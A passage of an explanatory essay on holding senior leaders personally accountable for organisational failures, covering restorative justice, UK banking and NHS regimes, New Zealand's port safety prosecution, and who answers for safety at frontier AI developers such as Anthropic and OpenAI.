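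So far the leaders have contributed mainly money, statements and preparation. All three organisations fund the work. Neil Brocklehurst, the Post Office's chief executive, said it was time to establish "a lasting and meaningful restorative justice programme". The three organisations hope to speak directly to postmasters, and the government has promised to prepare for "direct and personal apologies where we can", as quoted in Post Office Scandal's *Restorative Justice Council Subpostmaster report pt 1 arrives*.

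By July 2026 the Council was describing the foundations as "beginning to take shape". In *Putting Postmasters at the Centre of the Horizon Response*, it credited all three organisations with engaging with its recommendations and taking steps to support an independent programme, and said there was more to do. In late 2026 the programme is less than a year into a term that should last until 2031, so it is too early to judge whether the meetings will help. But the phrase "where we can" leaves open who will apologise, for which decision and by when.

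### Unequal sides

Critics of restorative justice worry about cases where one side is far more powerful. For example, a postmaster who lost her home and reputation because of a conviction may meet the organisation that prosecuted her. A facilitator can make sure everyone gets a turn to speak, but the organisation will still have more power.

Defenders reply that an ordinary trial is hardly more equal, because the company can usually afford better lawyers. They can also point to ways of strengthening the weaker side. Colonial Mutual Life's customers had their community councils in the room and the backing of a regulator that could have gone to court. Mesh Down Under helped design the process as well as attending it. Who convenes the meeting also matters. Restorative conferences for young offenders in Australia lost legitimacy with many Aboriginal people because the police often ran them.

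The Post Office programme has an independent convenor, but the three organisations pay for it, as they should. The Post Office Scandal website reported, citing an unnamed source, that the programme might need about £50 million. An organisation that pays each year can threaten to stop, so the Council would be safer if it received the money in advance.

The objection about inequality between offenders is harder to answer. In *Restorative Justice*, Mokhiber objects that American law applies retribution to street criminals but responds to the needs of corporate ones. He would accept restorative justice for both or retribution for both. Braithwaite agrees that there is a double standard, and wants much less punishment for the poor and more convictions of the powerful. Until that happens, a regulator that offers a company a restorative conference while the courts jail shoplifters adds to the unfairness,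 even if the conference goes well. The philosophical case for blaming reckless leaders supports the same conclusion.

### Who speaks, and what their lawyers allow

An executive who wants to explain a decision may have a lawyer telling him not to, because anything he admits could help a victim's family sue the company or a prosecutor charge him. That advice is rational as long as admissions have worse consequences than denials, so the most promising solutions change those consequences.

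The law can protect apologies. In England, under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence. New Zealand goes further, because its accident compensation scheme pays injured patients without proof of fault and largely prevents them from suing for damages. This probably made the mesh process easier to run there than in countries where patients rely on legal action, which is a reason for caution about copying the process elsewhere. Regulators can also reward candour, as Japan did when it treated companies leniently for voluntarily admitting to cartels. The conference itself can allow people to change their minds, as it did for Hiroshi, who could withdraw his admission at any point and have a court hear his case.

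None of this fully protects the explanation Price owes. He could safely say he was sorry, but if he also said he had told the pharmacist to telephone because he did not want a written record, he would give a prosecutor evidence. Where a serious charge is possible, the prosecutor may have to decide whether to bring it before the family can expect a frank conversation.

Even when lawyers are not an obstacle, it may be unclear who should speak, especially if the people who made the decision have left. A new chief executive can promise money and reform but cannot explain why her predecessor ignored a warning, and the predecessor, who could explain it, has no authority to promise anything. A postmaster who meets a current Post Office representative may be meeting someone who had nothing to do with the prosecution.

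Braithwaite's principle that everyone responsible should answer suggests inviting both someone with the authority to make commitments for the company and whoever made the decision. Former executives may refuse. A company could reduce that risk by making part of their deferred pay depend on attending, but it would have to write this into their contracts before anything went wrong.

### Apology as publicity

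A company may also attend a restorative meeting mainly to look good. Braithwaite has seen something similar in Australian aged care, where his own research team had encouraged a market in consultants to help homes improve. He describes consultants who arrived with checklists, made a few short-term changes that residents would notice, and then ran a slipshod survey of residents or their families. He connects this to legal scholar Miriam Baer's broader complaint that the market for corporate compliance is a "market in lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad.

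His main safeguard is to judge a company by what it does after the apology, and to move up the pyramid if it breaks its promises. This works when a regulator is watching the company, but it would not have helped the mesh patients, who did not know what had become of the 19 actions. Victims could also control the publicity. If the family decided whether Price's apology appeared in the newspapers, the hospital group would have less reason to offer an empty one.

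### Do companies reoffend less?

Restorative conferences seem to reduce reoffending by individuals. Australian National University cites a review by Heather Strang and Lawrence Sherman that found a significant reduction. But we can infer little about insurers from results for robbers and burglars, because a company has no family to speak to it with affection, and the executive who felt ashamed may leave within a few years.

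Braithwaite replies that the evidence for the alternative is no better. He cites Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues' 2016 meta-analysis of 58 studies, in which agencies that imposed heavier penalties were no better at preventing corporate crime. Prevention depended instead on the likelihood of detection and on whether the regulator had a variety of measures to choose from. This supports the idea of a pyramid and weakens the case for relying on severe punishment. It does not show that restorative meetings at the base contribute anything, because a regulator could have a variety of measures without them.

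The closest thing to a direct test is Australia's reform of nursing home regulation in the late 1980s. The government worked with the industry, unions and consumer groups to replace detailed rules with standards based on residents' care. An evaluation by Braithwaite and his colleagues, who had helped the government make the reform, found that both care and compliance with the law improved. But the standards and the style of enforcement changed at the same time, so it is unclear which caused the improvement.

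Reoffending by companies is difficult to measure. Braithwaite mentions research in which financial corporations averaged more than two offences a week, few of which the authorities detect. A company with no convictions in the five years after a conference may have reformed, or nobody may have inspected it. Researchers would need to inspect similar companies equally often, some after a conference and some after an ordinary penalty. They would also need to record who attended, since a meeting with a branch manager is a different treatment from a meeting with the chief executive.

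## What happens when the law assigns duties to senior leaders in advance?

A regulator that wants the right executive at a restorative conference first has to find out who made the decision. By then the executives have lawyers, and Price can say that purchasing was a matter for the finance committee. Some laws try to prevent this argument by assigning the duty before anything goes wrong. UK regulators hold each senior manager of a bank responsible for a stated part of its business. Safety law in Australia and New Zealand requires company officers to find out whether dangerous work is under control. The UK government plans to bar failed managers from senior NHS posts, but the law had not passed by late 2026. These duties make it easier to say who should answer for a disaster. But penalties are rare, and it is harder to show that the duties change how leaders behave.

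### A written statement for every senior banker

After the 2008 financial crisis, a UK parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped punishment because committees made the decisions and investigators could not tie a failure to any individual. The commission called this obstacle an "accountability firewall", according to an article on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' commentary. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England. In a 2020 answer to a freedom of information request, the FCA listed 811 banks, building societies and credit unions as covered from March 2016, 546 insurers from December 2018 and about 48,000 other firms from December 2019.

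A bank needs a regulator's approval before it appoints a chief executive, a finance director or certain other senior managers. Its application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business that the person will answer for. The regulators also prescribe certain responsibilities that the bank must assign to someone. A map shows how all the statements fit together, so that a gap between two managers' areas should be visible before it causes a problem.

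If the bank later breaks a rule, the regulator can look up which manager was responsible for that area. The manager is liable for the breach only if the regulator also shows that they failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it. The original 2013 legislation would have made senior bankers prove that they had taken such steps, but Parliament dropped that requirement before the regulators could use it. A separate conduct rule, described by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulatory standards.

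The "reasonable steps" test resembles the substitution test, since both compare the person with a competent peer in the same position. But in the "reasonable steps" test, a regulator or tribunal decides what was reasonable, so a manager who neglected a check could still fail even if every bank in the country neglected it too.

### TSB's chief information officer

In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new IT platform. According to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*, the failures that followed affected 5.2 million customers, some of whom waited more than six months for normal service, and TSB paid £32.7 million in redress. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022.

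Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the bank's compliance with the PRA's outsourcing rules, and so for its relationship with Sabis, the technology company in the same group that ran the migration. In 2023, the Bank of England announced that he had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB adequately managed and supervised this arrangement. Macfarlanes, another law firm, understood the PRA to have also found that he should not have given TSB's board the kind of assurance he did.

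The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) set the penalty at £116,600 and cut it to £81,620 because Abarca agreed to settle. That is about 1.6p for each affected customer, compared with about £9.36 for the bank's fine. A fine on an employee will always look small beside one on a bank, so the comparison is a poor measure of blame. A bigger weakness is that the notice came out almost exactly five years after the failure.

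Still, unlike any of the culpability algorithms, the PRA's case started from Abarca's duty and did not depend on tracing a bank clerk's error upwards. The PRA asked what he had done to check his supplier and found the answer inadequate. In the vial case, the equivalent question would be what Price did to find out whether the new packaging was safe, and his file would contain little evidence of any checks.

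### Few investigations, fewer penalties

Most senior managers whom the FCA investigates do not receive a penalty. HSF Kramer (2024), a law firm, analysed the FCA's figures for cases into senior managers under the regime:

| Year | Cases opened | Cases closed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | 6 |
| 2023 | 11 | 10 |
| 2024, part of the year | 1 | 16 |

Over the whole period, the FCA closed 32 cases and took action in two. In November 2024, in reply to another request, the FCA said it had 23 senior managers under investigation.

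An earlier count found 47 open investigations into people in senior management posts in March 2022. The two series must measure different things, because even if the FCA had opened no more cases that year, adding the later openings and subtracting all the closures would leave at least 27 open cases, not 23. The older figure probably included senior managers under investigation for other reasons, so the fall from 47 to 23 overstates the decline. The drop in new cases, from 11 in 2023 to one in part of 2024, does not depend on that comparison.

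Global Relay, a compliance company, reported one penalty from 64 FCA investigations, although more than half of those investigations were still open. Regulators imposed that penalty, a £642,430 fine, in 2018 on Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, after he tried to find out who wrote an anonymous whistleblowing letter. The case concerned something Staley did himself. Abarca's case is more relevant to boards and executives because it concerned a risk that he was supposed to manage through other people.

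The rate of penalties may be low because the FCA closes weak cases after investigating them properly, because it struggles to prove that managers failed to take reasonable steps, or because most managers do take them. The counts don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that a senior manager who breaks the rules has little reason to expect a fine.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the Treasury, the FCA and the PRA consulted on making the regime less burdensome. The PRA's final policy, *PS12/26*, describes a "widespread appetite to streamline the regime, but without undermining its benefits". Most of the first phase of changes took effect on 24 April 2026. The FCA's *PS26/6* lists changes to criminal record checks, references, statements of responsibilities and the thresholds above which a firm faces the strictest requirements. Both regulators also revised the 12-week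 rule, which lets someone stand in for an absent senior manager without approval.

The second phase would go further and needs changes to the Financial Services and Markets Act, as CMS's *First phase of Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead* explains. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* includes a shorter deadline than the current three months for regulators to decide on applications. When the first phase began, the FCA expected to consult on its part of the second phase later in 2026.

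So far the reforms reduce paperwork more than they reduce the duty. However, one of them lets firms update their statements of responsibilities less often. A statement is useful only if it was accurate on the day things went wrong, and less frequent updates will leave statements out of date on more days.

### What a chief executive must know about the wharf

Australian governments agreed on a model work health and safety law in 2011, and every state and territory except Victoria has since adopted it. New Zealand based its Health and Safety at Work Act 2015 on it. Both laws place a duty on a company's "officers", meaning its directors and the senior people who run it. The duty comes with the job, without anyone filing a statement, and is separate from the duty of oversight that directors may owe under company law.

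An officer must exercise due diligence to ensure that the company meets its own safety duties. In outline, this means taking reasonable steps to:

- keep up to date on health and safety matters;
- understand the company's operations and their hazards;
- make sure that it has suitable resources and processes for controlling the risks;
- make sure that information about incidents and hazards reaches someone who acts on it in time;
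- make sure that it has processes for complying with the law, and uses them;
- verify that people are really providing and using all of this.

Tony Gibson ran Ports of Auckland for more than a decade. In the early hours of 30 August 2020, a container fell from a crane at the port and killed Pala'amo Kalati, a lasher, who secured and released containers on ships. Maritime New Zealand, the regulator, prosecuted both the company and Gibson. *Gibson v Maritime New Zealand* (2026) sets out the charge that he had not done enough to make sure the port had written rules keeping people out of a suitable zone around working cranes, and applied them in practice. Maritime New Zealand also alleged that he had not taken reasonable steps to check that the port was providing the resources and processes it needed.

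The trial in *Maritime New Zealand v Gibson* ran from April to May 2024, and the judgment (Bonnar, 2024) followed in November. Judge Bonnar accepted that the head of a large company cannot supervise lashers and has to rely on other managers. But a chief executive may not simply rely on them, and needs to know enough about how people really do the work, including at night when few managers are present, to judge whether the company's controls are effective. Safety researchers call this work as done, as distinct from work as imagined, which is what the procedures describe. Lane Neave's *Appeal dismissed* notes that the judge regarded Gibson as a "good" chief executive but still found that his steps did not meet all the statutory standards.

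According to maritimelaw.co.nz's *Gibson v Maritime New Zealand*, Gibson appealed on the grounds that the port had extensive safety systems and that his own responsibilities were limited to setting policies, reporting lines and governance structures. He also complained that the judge had relied too heavily on Australian cases under slightly different legislation, and that the prosecution's main expert had worked from documents. On 31 March 2026 the High Court dismissed his appeal against both conviction and sentence. Simpson Grierson's *High Court upholds Gibson conviction* explains that the duty is personal, that an officer cannot delegate it, and that the size of the company makes no difference.

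*Former Auckland chief's appeal dismissed* (Crisp, 2026) reports that the penalty was a fine of NZ$130,000 and a further NZ$60,000 to Maritime New Zealand. The maximum fine for the offence was NZ$300,000, and New Zealand law prohibits insurance against the fine. The appeal ended five years and seven months after the death.

### No credit for not knowing

An executive who did not know about a danger can appeal to local rationality, arguing that their actions made sense given what they knew at the time. A duty to find out removes that excuse in advance, provided that the executive could reasonably have found out. Nobody had to prove that Gibson suspected anything, whereas a finding of wilful blindness would require that proof.

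Assigning duties in advance also leaves less room for hindsight. The offence is exposing someone to a risk of death or serious injury, so in principle Maritime New Zealand could have brought the same charge in July 2020, when everyone on the night shift was still alive. In practice the regulator acted after a death, and the judge knew about it. Marx wanted the response to depend on the choice and never on the harm. The Act is drafted to follow that principle, but its enforcement still mostly depends on harm.

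Maritime NZ's *Health and safety obligations highlighted in sentencing of former port chief executive* (2025) describes the conviction as the first of an officer of a large New Zealand company for breaching this duty. It came more than eight years after the Act took effect. Officers of small firms are easier to convict because they are often on site and know how people are working. This is somewhat perverse, because the duty was meant to reach leaders removed from the daily work.

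New Zealand's government, which took a different view of how far the duty should extend, announced in 2025 that it would amend the Act to separate governance from management, so that directors could leave the daily handling of risks to managers. The change would reassure non-executive directors, some of whom feared they would have to inspect worksites. It would not necessarily help a chief executive like Gibson, who counts as a manager. But a chief executive could also conclude from the change that the board has less reason to ask about the night shift.

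### From a fitness test to a barring list

The NHS has had a weaker rule since 2014, which requires every trust to satisfy itself that its directors are fit and proper persons. They must be of good character and competent, and must not have taken part in serious misconduct or mismanagement. Each trust applies the test to people it has chosen or already employs, and the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the inspectorate, mainly checks that the trust has a process for doing so.

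In 2019 a review by the barrister Tom Kark found that the fit and proper person test did not keep unsuitable directors out of the NHS or stop them from moving between trusts. Kark recommended full references, a central record of directors, and a body that could disbar them for serious misconduct. NHS England introduced standard references and records in 2023, but no body received the power to disbar directors.

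In July 2025 the UK government decided to create that power after all. The Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC), which regulates paramedics, physiotherapists and other professions, would keep a statutory list of people unfit to hold senior NHS posts. NHS Employers distinguishes this list from a professional register, which managers would have to qualify to join. The scheme would cover board directors and the managers who report directly to them. According to the managers' union MiP, the government would consider including the next grade down only after a thorough review.

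The Thirlwall Inquiry published its report on 15 September 2026. It examined how the Countess of Chester Hospital responded to a rise in the deaths of newborn babies in 2015 and 2016 and to doctors' suspicions of a nurse, Lucy Letby. Juries later convicted Letby of murder, and the inquiry did not examine whether those convictions were sound. Its findings on the managers concern what they did after doctors voiced suspicion.

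According to Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report*, the hospital's risk register had no entry on the newborn deaths until July 2016, a year after the problem became apparent, and the entry scored the risk to the hospital's reputation above the risk to patients. The board did not routinely receive information about newborn deaths. Managers did not contact the police until May 2017, and concern for the hospital's reputation contributed to the delay.

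Lady Justice Thirlwall recommended that barring powers cover all NHS managers, a much larger group than the government had in mind, and be in place by September 2027. She also recommended putting an individual duty of candour in managers' contracts and requiring evidence, when a senior manager moves between trusts, that they are not leaving because of misconduct or incapacity. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Government to act on Thirlwall patient safety recommendations* lists the barring scheme among measures under way but still describes it as "plans". Mills & Reeve, a law firm, had expected a three-month consultation on draft legislation in the second half of 2026, followed by rules from the HCPC. That timetable would make the September 2027 deadline hard to meet.

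Barring would stop a failed executive from running another hospital, if the HCPC had put him on the barred list. But the list does not establish which duties each person in a hospital has. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 37* describes the role of senior managers as a group, which includes providing enough qualified staff, well-equipped wards and medical supplies. Price could agree with all of that and still say that the vials were someone else's responsibility. In a bank, his statement of responsibilities would settle whether they were his.

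### Did just culture protect the managers?

*Has The NHS "Just Culture" Pendulum Swung Too Far?*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, interprets the Thirlwall report as a warning that the NHS may have become so intent on avoiding blame that it is reluctant to hold individuals to account. It suggests that some organisations have mistaken just culture for an absence of personal accountability.

This may be true of the NHS today, but the events in Chester are poor evidence for it. The managers called the police in May 2017, before NHS England published its first just culture guide in 2018. The inquiry's explanation was that they feared for the hospital's reputation and could not bring themselves to consider deliberate harm. Just culture has also never protected people who cause harm deliberately.

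### A criminal duty to tell the truth

A second NHS reform is part of the much wider Public Office (Accountability) Bill. The bill is known as the "Hillsborough Law" after the football stadium where a crush in 1989 killed 97 Liverpool supporters. The police then covered up their own mistakes. The bill would require public authorities and officials to be candid with inquiries and investigations, make it an offence to mislead the public, and replace the common law offence of misconduct in public office with two statutory ones. Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill* explains that it covers NHS bodies, as well as private companies that provide services under a contract with a public authority or have safety responsibilities connected to the incident under investigation.

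Lawless (2026) reports in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* that the House of Commons approved the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026, after a dispute over how it should apply to the intelligence services. The House of Lords first debated the bill's principles at its second reading on 1 September. The bill had not become law by 29 October, when PoliticsHome published *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinised enough* (2026).

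If the bill becomes law, it will change the advice that a lawyer gives someone like Price. Silence has usually been safer for an executive whose admissions could help a prosecutor, but under the bill, concealing the email to the pharmacist from an inquest could itself be a crime. Price would have to tell the truth to an investigation. Admissions would still be as risky as before, so he would have no more reason to tell the truth to the family in a restorative meeting. The bill also doesn't cover how carefully he should have bought the vials.

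### Three regimes compared

| | Senior Managers Regime | Officers' due diligence | NHS barring scheme (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is named | Each senior manager, in a written statement | Directors and top executives, through their posts | Board directors and their direct reports, as a class |
| What they owe | Reasonable steps to keep their area within the rules | Due diligence, including checks that controls work | Conduct under a code that the HCPC has yet to write |
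| Who checks | The FCA and the PRA | The safety regulator, then a court | The HCPC |
| What follows a breach | Fine, censure or ban | Fine, with prison for the gravest offence | A ban from senior NHS posts |

Of the five conditions for binding, the first two regimes do well on the person, the outside check and the consequence, but they lack a date. A duty to take reasonable steps is ongoing and has no deadline, so a regulator usually tests it only after something has failed. According to the PRA, Abarca's breach began on 7 March 2016, the day the regime started, and lasted until 22 April 2018.

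Some of the Thirlwall Inquiry's other recommendations have deadlines. *Chapter 45* requires every hospital trust to have board-level monitoring of all deaths of babies and children by 31 March 2027. Hospitals with a neonatal unit must also name a "lead reporter" who enters data at least weekly and reports to the board at least every six months. No director has to be named as responsible for acting on the data.

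Thirlwall also asked for outside checks, including unannounced CQC inspections to test whether a department's systems work. She found that most recommendations from three decades of NHS inquiries had never been implemented, and wanted the National Audit Office to audit progress. The government has announced a single tracker for recommendations from the main maternity and neonatal inquiries. A government tracker is a weaker check than an outside audit, because the government has to carry out many of the recommendations itself.

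### What personal duties do to leaders

The best-supported benefit is clarity, as managers seem to find some use in knowing where their own responsibilities end. When the PRA evaluated the banking regime in 2020, about 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. Those answers should be discounted somewhat because the firms were responding to their own regulator. More persuasive evidence came in 2025, when the Treasury invited the industry to ask for less regulation and respondents wanted to lighten the regime but keep it.

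Defensive record-keeping is an obvious risk. If a penalty depends on whether a manager took reasonable steps, lawyers will advise every manager to keep a file of those steps. The file could contain estimates and a review date, like Okafor's, or only minutes showing that a committee met. After Gibson's case, the second kind is less valuable. He could point to policies, committees and reporting lines, but the courts wanted to know whether anyone had checked that lashers kept away from working cranes. If a regulator asks for evidence of such checks, managers have less reason to produce paperwork for its own sake.

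NHS trusts have owed patients a duty of candour since 2014, and it falls on the organisation. According to a summary on Mondaq, Thirlwall found that NHS organisations generally used the duty as "a defensive mechanism" rather than as a way to involve families. Parents in Chester learned from the press that the death rate had risen. Extending the duty to individual managers might make them more candid, or it might give each of them a reason to consult a lawyer before speaking to a family.

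Naming senior people in advance makes it harder to scapegoat a clerk or a lasher, but blame can still fall on the wrong senior person. Abarca appears to be the only individual whom the regulators fined over the TSB migration, though the board had approved it and the bank's parent company owned the supplier. He did fail in a defined duty, but a statement of responsibilities makes it easy for a regulator to stop at the person named. Firms also draft these statements themselves, so a chief executive could give the most dangerous area to whichever colleague has the least influence. The main protection against that is the regulator's approval of each appointment.

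Opponents of the NHS scheme have other fears. A submission to the Thirlwall Inquiry lists possible drawbacks that the government itself had identified: barriers to entering the profession, a "chilling effect" from fear of sanctions, and vexatious complaints. The scheme does not yet exist, so there is no evidence of its effects either way. As a baseline, the 2025 NHS staff survey score for how safe staff feel to speak up was the lowest for five years, before any manager could be barred. If the score falls again after 2027, the scheme will be one of several possible causes.

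Whether personal duties make workplaces or banks safer is hardest to establish. Enforcement counts measure only what regulators do, and a court ruling decides only one case. A fall in deaths at work in New Zealand after 2016 would not show that leaders' duties were the cause, because the same Act also changed the duties of companies, workers and the regulator. A better study would compare ports or hospitals under the same law to see whether those whose leaders regularly check how work is actually done have fewer serious accidents than those whose leaders rely on reports.

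The duty to exercise due diligence had been in force for more than four years when Kalati died. Gibson had run the port throughout that time, and no court had yet told the head of a large company what the duty required on a night shift.

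## Who answers by name for safety at frontier AI developers?

New Zealand could convict Gibson because its safety law gives company officers a personal duty. Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the main laws that govern them put the duty on the company instead. Some developers have named a safety officer anyway, under policies they wrote and can change. Anthropic's officer has real authority over releases, but he also helps to run the work he is supposed to check. OpenAI's officer has a narrower job, and the chief executive makes the final decision on a release.

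### Five companies

The table gives the most recent named holders at Anthropic and OpenAI. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from safety frameworks those companies published in 2025. Such documents change quickly. Anthropic, for example, published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

| Company | Who is responsible | What they do | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
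| Anthropic | Jared Kaplan, Responsible Scaling Officer since October 2024; the policy states no reporting line | Approves risk reports and relevant release decisions, reviews major contracts, receives complaints | Kaplan, on paper, by withholding approval |
| OpenAI | Dylan Scandinaro, Head of Preparedness, appointed in February 2026; works within the Safety Systems team | Leads the tracking of dangerous capabilities and the design of safeguards | The chief executive or someone he designates |
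| Google DeepMind | Councils of senior staff | Review the case that a model is safe once it reaches a danger threshold | The council that reviews the case |
| Meta | "Senior-level decision-makers", whom the framework does not name | Review researchers' assessment of how risky a model is | Apparently the same group |
| xAI | "Risk owners" for particular dangers | Reduce the danger assigned to them | Unclear |

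A council can be a sensible way to decide a hard technical question, but it could recreate the "accountability firewall" that once protected senior bankers in the UK.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces the post to the company's first safety policy, in 2023. According to AI Productivity, a site that summarises AI news, co-founder Sam McCandlish held it until the policy's 2024 revision, when Kaplan, another co-founder, took over. *Who elected Anthropic*, a critical essay by vizierprime, also gives Kaplan the title. The current policy describes the post without naming anyone.

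Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. Internal experts draft it and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The trustees, who are meant to have no financial stake in the company, can elect most of its directors. Because models also come out between reports, the officer must separately approve "relevant" decisions to develop or release them. The policy does not define "relevant", and leaves questions of interpretation to the officer.

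On a natural reading of the policy, Kaplan can stop a release by refusing to approve it. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between him and Amodei. It requires the board and the trust to approve a risk report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regards these approvals as veto points but says that nothing in the policy is a commitment, because the company can change the text at any time. This slightly overstates how easily the text can be changed. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, so Amodei could not remove Kaplan's veto on his own. Amodei might be able to replace Kaplan, though. The policy does not specify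 who appoints the officer, who can dismiss him, or whether the trust would have any say.

### Checking his own models

A veto also offers little protection if its holder has strong reasons not to use it. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) reports that he oversees the development of its foundation models alongside other senior technical leaders. It is as if Price had been both the executive who wanted the saving and the pharmacist who wrote the warning letter.

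He also has a great deal of money at stake. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, in an offering that could value it at up to $2 trillion. Mint's *IPO* puts Kaplan's holding at about 242.4 million shares, slightly more than Amodei's. A long delay to an important model could cost him more than any regulator is likely to fine him.

The arrangement still has advantages. Kaplan understands the models, and a co-founder is hard to push aside. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders will together control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, though not the election of the directors whom the trust chooses. An outsider with no shares would have less reason to give approval, but might soon lose the job after refusing it. The policy also offers some protection against a compromised officer. Staff can report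 a breach to an executive who does not report to Kaplan, and if the complaint is about his own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

Still, Kaplan has not behaved much like an independent inspector. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, he publicly defended the change. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes him as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He may have been right, but a safety officer whose main job was to check the company would normally leave arguments about competition to someone else.

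### OpenAI's head of preparedness

OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, at $555,000 a year plus equity. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told applicants to expect "a stressful job" (Fortune, 2025). The job went to Dylan Scandinaro, who came from a safety post at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. He wrote that AI carried risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm".

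OpenAI's head of preparedness leads the technical strategy and execution of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The job involves tracking what new models can do, working out how they might cause severe harm, and designing safeguards. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Calls for a Head of Preparedness at OpenAI* places the post within the Safety Systems team, which works more broadly to ensure that the company develops and releases its most capable models responsibly.

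None of this gives the head of preparedness a veto. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to release the model and accept the remaining risk, and a board committee oversees the decision. The head of preparedness can influence the outcome through the tests he designs and the results he reports. He could also resign, which would embarrass the company. But if he thinks a model needs another month of testing and Altman disagrees, the decision is Altman's under the framework.

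The post has also sometimes changed hands quickly. OpenAI announced its first head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, in October 2023 and moved him to other work in July 2024. Someone investigating a failure that developed slowly could find that the person in charge when it began had left the job before anyone noticed it.

### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. The code is unusually specific about people. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to allocating responsibility for "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from their models, at every level of the organisation. The code divides the work into four jobs:

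- Oversight, which can go to a committee of the board.
- Ownership of the risk, which goes to the executives who run the activities that create it, such as the head of research or of products.
- Support and monitoring, which goes to another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run those activities.
- Assurance, which internal auditors or outsiders provide.

Kaplan's two posts fit this scheme badly, because a leader of model development is a natural owner of the risk, while his duties as Responsible Scaling Officer look more like monitoring. Anthropic has signed the code and may satisfy it by having another executive do the monitoring. If so, it would help to know who that is.

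Unlike Reason's decision tree, the code assigns the risk in advance to the people whose decisions create it. But the company is liable for a breach. The AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and has no separate fine for the head of research. Meta, which declined to sign the code, still has to comply with the Act but has not made the code's commitment to allocate responsibility among its executives.

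California's law, SB 53, requires less information about individuals. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes the law as the first in the country to make large AI developers publish how they try to prevent public safety risks. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, listed the law's other main requirements: summaries of risk assessments before the release of powerful new models, reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protection for whistleblowers. A developer that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If Anthropic is worth $2 trillion, the maximum penalty for one violation is half a millionth of its value. The attorney general can seek the penalty from the developer but not from a safety officer.

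SB 53 also helps safety officers through its whistleblower protections, which cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include someone like Scandinaro. If he told the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public, OpenAI could not lawfully retaliate. The protections do not give him the power to stop a release, but they make it harder to silence him afterwards.

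Anthropic meets the California requirement with its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Kaplan's duties are in the voluntary policy, so failing to perform them would not by itself seem to break the law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, that the compliance framework is the weaker of the two and contains nothing binding about models that the company uses only internally. If Calvin is right, the rule on those models is only in the voluntary policy, which has a responsible officer but no legal force on this point.

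New York came closer to requiring a responsible individual. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required large developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance with their safety protocols. The state then rewrote much of the act to follow California's law, so the 2025 wording is not a reliable guide to what developers must do when the act takes effect in January 2027. Even in the 2025 version, the penalties applied to the developer, so the designated person would have been a contact for the attorney general but not personally liable.

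A UK bank regulator, by contrast, can fine the senior manager whose area failed. AI companies are not volunteering for anything similar. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five principles for legislation on frontier AI, none of which is personal duties for executives: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control of the overall pace.

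### The moral crumple zone

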